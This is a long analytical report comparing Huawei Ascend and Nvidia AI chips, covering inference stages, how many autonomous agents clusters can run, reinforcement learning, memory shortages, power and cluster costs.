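According to Shan and colleagues, Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT use the same logic die, with PR standing for "prefill and recommendation" and DT for "decode and training". The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of Huawei's own memory and a peak of 2 petaFLOP/s in FP4, according to Epoch AI. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of faster memory, according to the cloud company Spheron.

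The cheaper memory is good enough for prefill, as the arithmetic at the start of this section shows. With about 1 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit formats and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, a 950PR can do about 625 operations per byte read from memory. Any prompt of more than about 310 tokens therefore keeps its arithmetic units busy, at least in a model without experts, and faster memory would sit partly idle. In decode, the same chip would take 2.5 times as long to read the weights as a 950DT, which has 4 TB/s. Splitting the product lets Huawei save its scarce fast memory for decode, where the extra bandwidth is useful.

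Separating the two stages also helps on identical chips. When one group of chips does both, a long prompt can delay other users' answers. NVIDIA reports that running prefill and decode on separate Blackwell chips made the MiniMax M3 model four times as fast for each user on 32,000-token inputs, without reducing throughput or adding chips. This method also depends on good network links, because the prefill chips have to send the stored context to the decode chips.

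Buying two kinds of chip is riskier than dividing one kind into two groups. An operator with identical chips can move some from prefill to decode when demand changes, but a 950PR is a poor decode chip. The right mix is also hard to predict, because services increasingly reuse stored context from earlier requests. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, reusing 90% of the input more than doubled prefill throughput. The columnist in 钛媒体 thinks DeepSeek's live service avoids most of its prefill this way, which would mean it needs far more 950DTs than 950PRs.

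Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found that both chips come in many variants, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Only some of the dies and memory stacks that Huawei gets meet the full specification, so it pairs weaker memory with weaker logic and sells the result as a lower grade, whereas Nvidia sorts only its logic this way. A benchmark of one 950DT may therefore overstate the performance of another, and an operator that mixes grades has to give the weaker chips less work or let the stronger ones wait for them.

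## Running many autonomous agents

A developer can divide its chips among agents as easily as among chat users if the agents work on separate tasks. An agent fixing a bug in one program doesn't need to exchange data with an agent searching the web for someone else. The number of agents a developer can run therefore grows with its total compute, even if each chip is weak. But each agent takes many steps in a row, and running more agents doesn't help any one of them finish sooner.

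### Long contexts and many pauses

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, which holds the record of the task so far, and writes a short instruction, such as a command to run a test. A tool carries out the instruction, the software adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next instruction. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) compares several logs of agent work with logs of chat. In the longest coding log, sessions averaged 83 turns and about 154,000 input tokens per model call. Sessions on an ordinary chat service averaged 1.9 turns and 2,300 input tokens per call.

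For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected that coding record from 43 developers who used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. In the median step, the model reused 119,000 tokens of stored context, read 875 new tokens and wrote 214. These were the researchers' own sessions, and not all coding work is like this. Another coding service in the comparison averaged 1.6 turns and 5,700 tokens.

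Storing the context avoids most prefill work. According to *CacheWise* (2026), coding agents' ratio of prefill to decode would otherwise be about 21 times that of chatbots. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* that decode takes most of the model's time when the context is stored. Agents therefore depend heavily on memory.

The contexts take up a lot of memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the stored context of Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, at 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. At that rate, a 119,000-token context takes up 4.2 gigabytes. A GB200 in a 72-chip rack can hold about 43 contexts of that size alongside its share of the model.

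Requests with long contexts also slow down other requests on the same chips. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, timed a request with 10,000 tokens of context. It took 8.0 milliseconds per token when it ran alone and 14.4 when it shared the chips with two requests of 128,000 tokens each.

Agents spend much of their time waiting. In TraceLab, tools took about 60% of the time between a user's request and the final answer. Chang and colleagues studied 35,037 sessions of a coding agent in everyday use and found that the median session was active for only 20% of its lifetime. It spent the rest waiting for approval, new instructions or another agent's result, usually for one to ten minutes at a time.

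### How many agents a cluster can run

The basic count is a division:

**agents running at once = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per agent**

If each chip produces 1,500 tokens per second, a cluster of 100,000 chips produces 150 million, enough to run 3 million agents at 50 tokens per second each. At 200 tokens per second each, the same cluster could run at most 750,000 agents, and fewer in practice, because a chip's total output falls when each agent runs faster.

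A speed of 50 is close to what coding agents get today. Zhu and colleagues measured medians of 47 tokens per second for Anthropic's agent and 34 for OpenAI's, including the wait for the first token. The output of each chip is harder to pin down because it depends on the length of the context. Epoch AI estimated what the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6 and gave each user at least 35 tokens per second:

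| Input per request (tokens) | Total output (tokens/s) | Output per chip (tokens/s) | Agents at 35 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 5,900 | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1,800 | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 150 | 14 million |

The estimate for 128,000 tokens is too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI treated every request as new, so the chips had to process all 128,000 tokens to write 1,000. The agents in TraceLab reused 96% of their input and processed only about 12.5 tokens for each one they wrote.

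Chips running autonomous agents still have to read the long context during decode. Epoch AI inferred from benchmark results that chips achieve about 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. At that rate, a GB200 could generate about 570 tokens per second for agents with 119,000 tokens of context, or up to three times as many if the software guesses several tokens ahead. For long coding sessions, 1,500 tokens per second per chip is possible but optimistic.

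The same calculation applies to weaker chips. Going by DeepSeek's performance charts, about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs would run as many agents as 100,000 B200s, at the same speed. The Ascends would also have more than twice as much memory for the agents' contexts, and they could be spread across hundreds of separate clusters.

The 3 million agents in the example are only those writing at a given moment. If agents spend 60% of their time waiting for tools, the same chips could serve 7.5 million of them. At 4.2 gigabytes each, their contexts would fill about 31 petabytes, but 100,000 GB200s have only about 19 petabytes of HBM. The operator would have to move waiting agents' contexts to cheaper memory and bring them back when the tools finish.

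### When a faster agent beats more agents

A task of one million sequential tokens takes 5.6 hours at 50 tokens per second and 1.4 hours at 200. Adding more agents doesn't shorten the task, because each step depends on the one before.

Speed is less valuable than these figures suggest because agents also spend time waiting for tools. If the slower agent spends 60% of its time waiting, the whole task takes 13.9 hours, including 8.3 hours of tool use. An agent four times as fast still needs those 8.3 hours and finishes after 9.7, saving only 30% of the time. Better AI chips would do little to shorten the tool time, since most tools run on ordinary processors.

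Many tasks can be partly divided. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computer science, gives the greatest possible speedup from *s* agents when a share *p* of the work can run in parallel:

**speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

If half the work can run in parallel, even an unlimited number of agents can only double the speed. If 95% can, the limit is 20 times. The law also tells us how many slow agents it takes to match a fast one, if we ignore tools and the cost of coordination:

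| Share of the work that can run in parallel | Agents at 50 tokens/s needed to match one at 200 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 75% or less | No number is enough |

A developer with weak chips can still run fast agents. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reached 138 tokens per second on Ascend 950s, well above the speeds in TraceLab. The developer falls behind only near the top of the range of speeds, because of the fixed delays between chips.

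### Teams of agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five agents. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on earlier ones. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speedup over a single agent was 1.36. When the agents divided the work themselves, it was 0.88, a slowdown. These agents overwrote each other's files, started subtasks too early and exchanged messages without making progress.

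On the most sequential tasks, teams with assigned subtasks used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but were only 1.13 times as fast. A developer short of compute would do better to use the extra tokens on other tasks.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured the quality of the results instead, comparing single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. On financial analysis, which divides easily into questions that can be worked on separately, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each move depends on earlier ones, a team of agents working independently did 70% worse than a single agent. Independent agents also let far more errors through to the final answer than teams in which a coordinator checked the work.

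Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks that the single agent already got right more than 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results. They also gave teams and single agents the same total budget, so each team member had less to work with. That is a fair test for a developer dividing a fixed supply of compute, but it understates what extra chips can do, because a developer with more chips could give every agent a full budget.

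Communication becomes a bigger problem as teams grow. If every agent exchanges messages with every other, five agents have 10 channels between them and 100 agents have 4,950. In experiments from *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), token use grew with the square of the number of agents, while performance rose at first and then fell. Some of the tests used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, so the best team size is probably different for current models. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern and recommends restricting which agents communicate with each other.

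### Many attempts at one task

Agents can avoid the costs of coordination by each attempting the whole task alone. The developer then keeps the best result. If each attempt has a chance *q* of success and the attempts are independent, then with *n* attempts:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^n**

If an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, ten attempts will produce at least one success 65% of the time, and 44 attempts will do so 99% of the time. Running repeated attempts is a good use for many weak chips, but the developer needs a reliable way to recognise success, such as a test that the finished program must pass.

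The attempts also have to fail for different reasons, but copies of the same model often make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small trial to estimate how many agents in a group contribute independent evidence. In some cases this number levels off, and adding agents no longer helps. If 100 attempts were worth only ten independent ones, the chance of success in the example would still be 65%.

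### Reinforcement learning

Developers also use large numbers of attempts to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The updated model then makes the next round of attempts.

Generating the attempts is a form of inference, and each attempt is independent of the others, so a developer can spread them over many loosely connected groups of chips. Only the step that adjusts the parameters needs a tightly connected cluster.

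After each update, the other groups need the new parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, that is a terabyte, which takes more than 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. However, *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that only about 1% of the parameters change in each step. Sending just those would take about eight seconds, plus some time to send their positions. AuroraRL also lets the chips generate attempts with a version of the model that is one update old, so they don't stop while the new parameters arrive.

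Several developers have trained models this way. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on a worldwide network that anyone with suitable chips could join. *ECHO-2* (2026) reports that models with 4 and 8 billion parameters performed as well as they did with centralised training, at much lower cost.

The best-documented large run is Composer 2's, a coding model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the software company Cursor. According to Machine Learning at Scale's *Cursor Composer 2 report deep dive*, Cursor used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. The model tested its code on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* quotes a statement that the run used three and sometimes four clusters around the world. Fireworks supplied the system for generating attempts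 and sells such services, so it has an interest in making the method look good. The run is good evidence that a developer can combine distant clusters, but it doesn't show how well weak chips would do, because Cursor also trained on Blackwell chips.

Fast reinforcement learning for large reasoning models, which write long chains of text before they answer, arguably needs large scale-up domains. Each update can start only after the attempts it uses are finished. If an attempt takes a million sequential tokens, 1,000 successive rounds take 231 days at 50 tokens per second and 58 days at 200. Extra chips can generate more attempts for each update, but they can't shorten each round. On this view, a developer could pre-train a large model on H100s in groups of eight, but would need much larger domains to run it fast enough for this kind of training.

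This matters less when attempts are short. At 50,000 tokens each, 1,000 rounds take less than 12 days even at 50 tokens per second. Developers can also start new attempts before the old ones finish, if they accept that some will come from an outdated version of the model. The argument is also more about the size of the domain than the strength of each chip. Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix may suit this work better than eight-chip H200 servers, even though the H200 is the better chip.

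### A million hackers against a thousand

Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Huang just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Patel argued that a million AI hackers run by China would be much more dangerous than a thousand, so it mattered how much compute China had for inference. Huang replied that China already had more than enough compute for the threat Patel described.

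Hacking suits large numbers of agents unusually well because they can examine different programs without communicating, and a working attack is easy to recognise. But Patel's example exaggerates the difference that compute would make. If each agent uses 50 tokens per second and each chip generates 1,500, a million agents need about 33,000 chips and a thousand need about 33. If China had a tenth of the American compute, as Patel suggested elsewhere in the interview, it could run 100,000 agents for every million American ones.

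Huang is right that a country with weaker chips could run many agents. But this doesn't answer Patel's point about relative numbers, because the country with more total compute can still run more. Numbers would also matter for defence, since Huang expects thousands of agents to guard each highly capable one.

### How many agents developers can run

The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025. It put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million per second. That would be enough for 4.4 million agents, each generating 50 tokens per second.

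Epoch AI then converted the tokens into human work in two ways. A person thinks roughly 240,000 tokens per working day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of about 80 million people. But on software tasks, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined estimate, which covers only tasks that AI could already do, was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

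OpenAI has gained a lot of compute since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five developers used at the end of 2025. The agent counts below are rough calculations from its figures, assuming that every developer spends half its compute on inference, as OpenAI did in 2025, and gets about 460 tokens per second from each H100-equivalent, as in the October estimate.

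| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Agents at 50 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 8.0 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 7.3 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 5.5 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 4.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 2.8 million |

These numbers would apply only if agents used all the inference capacity, leaving none for chat. Larger models or longer contexts would lower them. But OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on compute in 2026, so its capacity is probably now well above the figure in the table.

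Agent use inside OpenAI is growing fast. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1% of the company's internal coding agent users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans.

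The agents still needed a lot of supervision. When they succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. As long as that is true, a developer with millions of agents could run out of people to direct them before it runs out of chips.

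## What the extra chips cost in wafers, memory, power and money

A developer with weaker chips needs more of them in every workload. Pre-training, for example, takes about 3.2 Ascend 910Cs for each GB200, and serving DeepSeek's model takes a little over three Ascend 950DTs for each B200. China has electricity to spare, but Chinese companies can't make nearly enough chips, mainly because they are short of memory. Huang was therefore only half right when he told Patel that needing more chips was no great obstacle because China had both spare electricity and spare manufacturing capacity.

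### How many chips Huawei and Nvidia make

Epoch AI estimates the two companies' output for 2026 as follows:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Nvidia makes four times as many chips as Huawei, and each provides nearly seven times the computing power on average, so Nvidia's total is about 26 times Huawei's. Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips a year to match Nvidia with its current mix. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the computing power it produces is 6% of Nvidia's.

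A B300 does 4.5 to 5 petaFLOP/s in FP8, and an Ascend 950 does about 1 petaFLOP/s. The average gap per chip is larger than that because Nvidia has also started selling the much faster Rubin, which raises its average.

Estimates of Huawei's production have varied widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 chips from the whole of China, while Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, expected 805,000 from Huawei alone. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, tested whether this uncertainty matters by assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, twice his own central estimates. Even then, Huawei would produce compute equal to only about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Its share falls even though its production doubles, because Nvidia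 also makes more chips each year and improves them faster. McGuire wants the United States to keep its export controls, but his generous assumptions about Huawei weaken the case for them, and he still reaches nearly the same result as Epoch AI.

### More silicon for the same work

Weak chips also reduce the total compute a country can produce, because each unit of compute uses more materials. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's logic dies, can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. Taiwan's TSMC can fit about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

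An Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and a B200 has two of at most about 850 each. Per petaFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic, the 910C uses about 1,700 square millimetres of silicon and the B200 at most about 760.

A designer can make up for sparse transistors with bigger dies, but a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of working dies, called the yield, is roughly:

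**yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)**

Epoch AI gives an example based on Huawei's Kirin smartphone chip. If 70% of these small dies work, the formula gives the following yields for larger dies with the same density of defects:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin smartphone chip | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950, one of two logic dies | 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, one of two logic dies | 665 | 18% |
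| A die near the maximum size | 800 | 12% |

The 70% is only an assumption, but it helps explain why Huawei made the newer Ascend 950 about a third slower than the 910C, measured in H100-equivalents. McGuire took the slowdown as a possible sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips in China. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yields, since TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies and the 950 depends much more on SMIC. At the yields in the table, two working dies for a 950 take about 2,300 square millimetres of wafer and two for a 910C take about 7,500, so the 950 needs less than half as much wafer per unit of compute.

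Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic in each Ascend from 2030, which makes yield even more important. If 70% of Kirin dies work, both dies work in about half of two-die stacks. For 800-square-millimetre dies, Epoch AI estimates that share at about 1%.

For now, though, Huawei can get enough logic dies. It obtained 2.9 million from TSMC through a front company, in breach of US export controls. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and thought a third of that would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. They concluded that high-bandwidth memory was the bottleneck.

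### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for HBM. In December 2024 the US government announced controls on exports of HBM to China, which took full effect at the end of the month. Between the announcement and that date, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs with eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

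Weak chips make this shortage worse. Huawei's CloudMatrix has about 6 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) of 16-bit compute per gigabyte of HBM, while Nvidia's NVL72 has 13, so Huawei needs about twice as much HBM for the same total compute. The extra memory does help Ascend chips in decode.

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only recently begun to produce HBM in quantity. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that it would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and that Huawei would therefore make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI now thinks that Huawei's output will nearly double instead, with this mix of chips and memory:

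| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Patel and colleagues' prediction about Chinese HBM was close. It was off because they thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei found a use for it by designing the 950PR for prefill. This was a clever way around the shortage, though half of Huawei's output is now chips that are poor at decode.

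Patel and colleagues also estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equal to about 3.8 million H100s. That is more than four times its actual output and about a sixth of Nvidia's. This would close much of the gap in chip numbers, but each Huawei chip would still be much weaker.

### Sold-out chips and rising prices

Shortages of Huawei's chips suggest that China has none to spare. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that buyers could no longer get the 910C. In September Huawei admitted that it could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

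Prices have risen too. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that the 950DT's price had gone up by 20% to 50% in two months. Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy HBM on the grey market, where it typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. The table compares the new Chinese prices with Epoch AI's rough figure of $40,000 for a B300:

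| Chip | Price | Price per H100-equivalent | Memory bandwidth per $1,000 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | over $16,400 | $21,600 | 195 |
| Ascend 950PR | over $11,900 | $23,600 | 134 |
| Ascend 950DT | over $37,300 | $74,000 | 107 |
| Nvidia B300 | about $40,000 | $16,000 | 200 |

The 950DT costs about three times as much as the 950PR, although both have the same logic die. Most of the difference is presumably the price of fast memory. Epoch AI had assumed a 950DT would cost about $20,000, which would have given it the same memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300. At the new price, it offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar.

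The 910C is much better value. It costs about a third more than a B300 per H100-equivalent and is about level on memory bandwidth. A Chinese developer could easily accept those terms, but Huawei has no 910Cs left to sell.

Xu says that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), and Reuters' sources call Huawei the largest domestic supplier to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A smaller chipmaker, Iluvatar CoreX, has given ByteDance chips that it had set aside for its own use. These reports are good evidence that Chinese companies want Ascends, but also suggest that demand is well ahead of supply.

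### Huawei's output with only Chinese memory

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend on Chinese HBM, smuggling and slower kinds of memory. Epoch AI calculated how far behind Nvidia it would be with Chinese HBM alone:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |
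| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

In 2028, Nvidia would have 11 times as much memory as Huawei and 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, which would give it 99 times as much compute. Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT is expanding quickly. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast in which CXMT goes from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM by then, with the rest going to rivals such as Cambricon.

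But Nvidia's chips are also improving. Epoch AI expects most of Nvidia's 2028 output to be Rubin Ultras, each with about 38 petaFLOP/s in FP4 and 256 gigabytes of memory. If Huawei could get as much compute from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, its share would be 9% instead of 1%. By 2028, Huawei's weaker chips would therefore hold it back almost as much as its shortage of memory.

The ninefold figure is uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory the Rubin Ultra will have. Reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If the chip had 512 gigabytes and the same arithmetic speed, Nvidia would make fewer of them from the same memory supply, and Huawei's share would rise to about 2%.

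### Estimates kinder to Huawei

Huawei is unlikely to rely on Chinese HBM alone. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would produce about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. The smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch AI calls this scenario implausible.

Huawei's outlook also improves over a longer period. If China made 2 million wafers of memory a month by the end of 2030 and used 30% of them for HBM, Epoch AI roughly calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be a large increase from 880,000, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

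Since Epoch AI made its main forecast, Huawei has also raised its performance target for the next two generations of Ascend from a fourfold to a sevenfold increase, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's summary of its research. The target rose partly because Huawei is designing the chips to do more in formats with fewer bits. If all the extra gain arrived by 2028 and developers could use it, Huawei's share with Chinese HBM alone would still be under 2%. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

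Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI compute production, so including China's other chipmakers would raise the Chinese total for 2026 from about 4% of Nvidia's output to about 5%.

Under any of these estimates, China could not match Nvidia by making more chips. The output in the more generous estimates would still matter a great deal to a Chinese developer, since 11 million H100-equivalents in a year is more than five times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

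### H200s made in place of B200s

Chinese developers could also get more chips if Nvidia made older ones for them. But when materials are scarce, this leaves Nvidia with fewer new chips for everyone else. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates how many fewer.

An H200 contains six stacks of HBM and a B200 contains eight of the same kind, so each H200 uses three quarters as much memory as a B200. If memory makers cannot increase their output, making 100,000 H200s for export to China could displace about 75,000 B200s. China would gain 198 exaFLOP/s in FP8, and Nvidia's other customers would lose 338, or 1.7 times as much.

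IFP's figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the supply of HBM is completely fixed. That was nearly true in 2026. All three big memory makers had sold their full output for the year, and TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could supply. As further evidence, IFP notes that Nvidia reportedly switched production capacity from H200s to Rubins when Chinese approval for H200 imports was delayed in early 2026.

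The calculation doesn't apply to H200s already made, and Nvidia had about 700,000 of those in stock in late 2025. The result also depends on which component is scarcest. An H200 has one large logic die, and a B200 has two of roughly the same size. If logic dies were the limit, 100,000 H200s would displace only 50,000 B200s, and other customers would lose 225 exaFLOP/s, slightly more than China would gain. Most of the 1.7-fold loss comes from the amount of memory in an H200, a problem Huawei also has with the Ascend.

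### How far cheap electricity helps

Weaker chips also need more electricity for the same compute. A CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts and an NVL72 draws 145, according to the SemiAnalysis figures in Tom's Hardware. CloudMatrix has higher peak compute, but it still uses 2.3 times as much power per FLOP/s. Patel and colleagues give a ratio of 2.5 in their article on the system.

A gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would run:

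| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 1,790 | 6,900 |
| AI chips | 687,000 | 497,000 |
| Peak 16-bit compute (FLOP/s) | 0.54 × 10^21 | 1.24 × 10^21 |

A real site would run fewer of either, since cooling uses part of the site's power. CloudMatrix's disadvantage is smaller in decode, since it uses only 1.8 times as much power per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth. The gap will probably grow with newer chips, because Nvidia claims Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell.

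China can easily supply the extra power. It generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026), and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030. If each of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026 drew as much power as a 910C in a CloudMatrix, they would need about 2.2 gigawatts in total. China plans to add more than a hundred times that much capacity each year on average. These figures support the conclusion Patel and colleagues reached in 2025, that China was short of chips but not of power.

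Electricity is a more serious problem in the United States, so efficient chips matter most there, and American developers already have them. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026, most of them probably for American data centres, would need about 12 gigawatts even if each drew no more power than a GB200. Yew and Wen report that new transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years to build, and that waiting times for important grid equipment have doubled in three years. With a fixed grid connection, an American developer can get 2.3 times as much compute from NVL72s as from CloudMatrix systems.

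Cheap power doesn't save much money, either. IFP, using data from Epoch AI, puts energy at about 10% of the cost of a large training cluster. Figures from SemiAnalysis suggest a similar share. In its *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar*, a GB200 in an NVL72 costs its owner $1.86 an hour. It draws about 2 kilowatts, which costs 16 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 9% of the total.

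Free electricity would therefore make an Nvidia cluster only about 10% cheaper. At American electricity prices, a cluster that used 2.3 times as much energy would cost about 13% more to build and run, if everything else cost the same. If that cluster paid half the American price for electricity, it would cost only 1.5% more than an Nvidia cluster paying the full price. Cheap electricity can offset most of the extra energy cost of inefficient chips, but it doesn't save enough to buy many more of them.

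### The price of matching a B300 cluster with H200s

How much more would a developer pay in total if it could buy as many weaker chips as it wanted? IFP estimated that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than a cluster of B300s with the same FP8 speed. Its figures for servers with eight chips each are enough to rebuild the estimate:

| | B300 server | H200 server |
|---|---|---|
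| FP8 arithmetic (petaFLOP/s) | 36 | 16 |
| Rental price per hour | $41.24 | $22.58 |
| Maximum power (kilowatts) | 15.1 | 10.2 |

Matching one B300 server takes 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25 H200 servers. If the B300 cluster costs 100 units, IFP's cost shares are 71 for servers, 19 for networking and 10 for energy. We can scale each of these separately:

| | B300 cluster | Multiply by | H200 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
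| Servers | 71 | 2.25 × 22.58 ÷ 41.24 = 1.23 | 87 |
| Networking | 19 | 2.25 | 43 |
| Energy | 10 | 2.25 × 10.2 ÷ 15.1 = 1.52 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | | 145 |

This gives an extra cost of 45%. A larger cluster may also need another layer of switches, which IFP includes but this calculation leaves out, so 50% is reasonable.

More than half of the extra cost comes from networking, although networking made up less than a fifth of the original cost. IFP assumes that connecting a chip costs the same regardless of the chip's speed. This may be too pessimistic, because a slower chip often needs only a slower connection. If the network cost the same for both clusters, the H200 cluster would be only about 22% more expensive.

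Other assumptions favour the H200. IFP estimated the servers' relative purchase prices from rental prices, but the H200s offered to China reportedly cost $27,000 each. Using that price and $40,000 for a B300 raises the total from 145 to about 166. The estimate also assumes equal utilisation. If the H200 cluster reached 36% and the B300 cluster 40%, the H200 cluster would need to be 11% larger, raising the total from 145 to about 162. If developers learned to train in FP4, which the H200 doesn't support, the H200 cluster would cost more than four times as much as the B300 cluster.

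We can do the same rough calculation for the Ascend 910C. For 16-bit training, a developer needs about 3.2 of them to match one B300. At $16,400 per chip, the servers would cost about 93 units, assuming other server costs scale with the chips. Networking would cost about 61 and energy about 23 at American prices, for a total of 177. With electricity at half the price, the total would be about 165. Lower utilisation, more frequent failures and Huawei's optical links would probably add to this.

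A large company or a government could pay a premium of 65% to 80% for an important training run, but it might be unable to buy the chips at any price. Even at the utilisation of a good Nvidia cluster, the run of 10^27 operations described in the section on pre-training would need 371,000 Ascend 910Cs, which is 86% of all the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

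## Where the total amount of compute decides the outcome

A developer that can't assemble 371,000 Ascends for a single training run can still use the chips it has to run many research experiments at once and serve many users, and a country can divide its chips among many developers. None of these uses requires one huge cluster, so total compute limits them much more than per-chip performance does.

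### Research experiments

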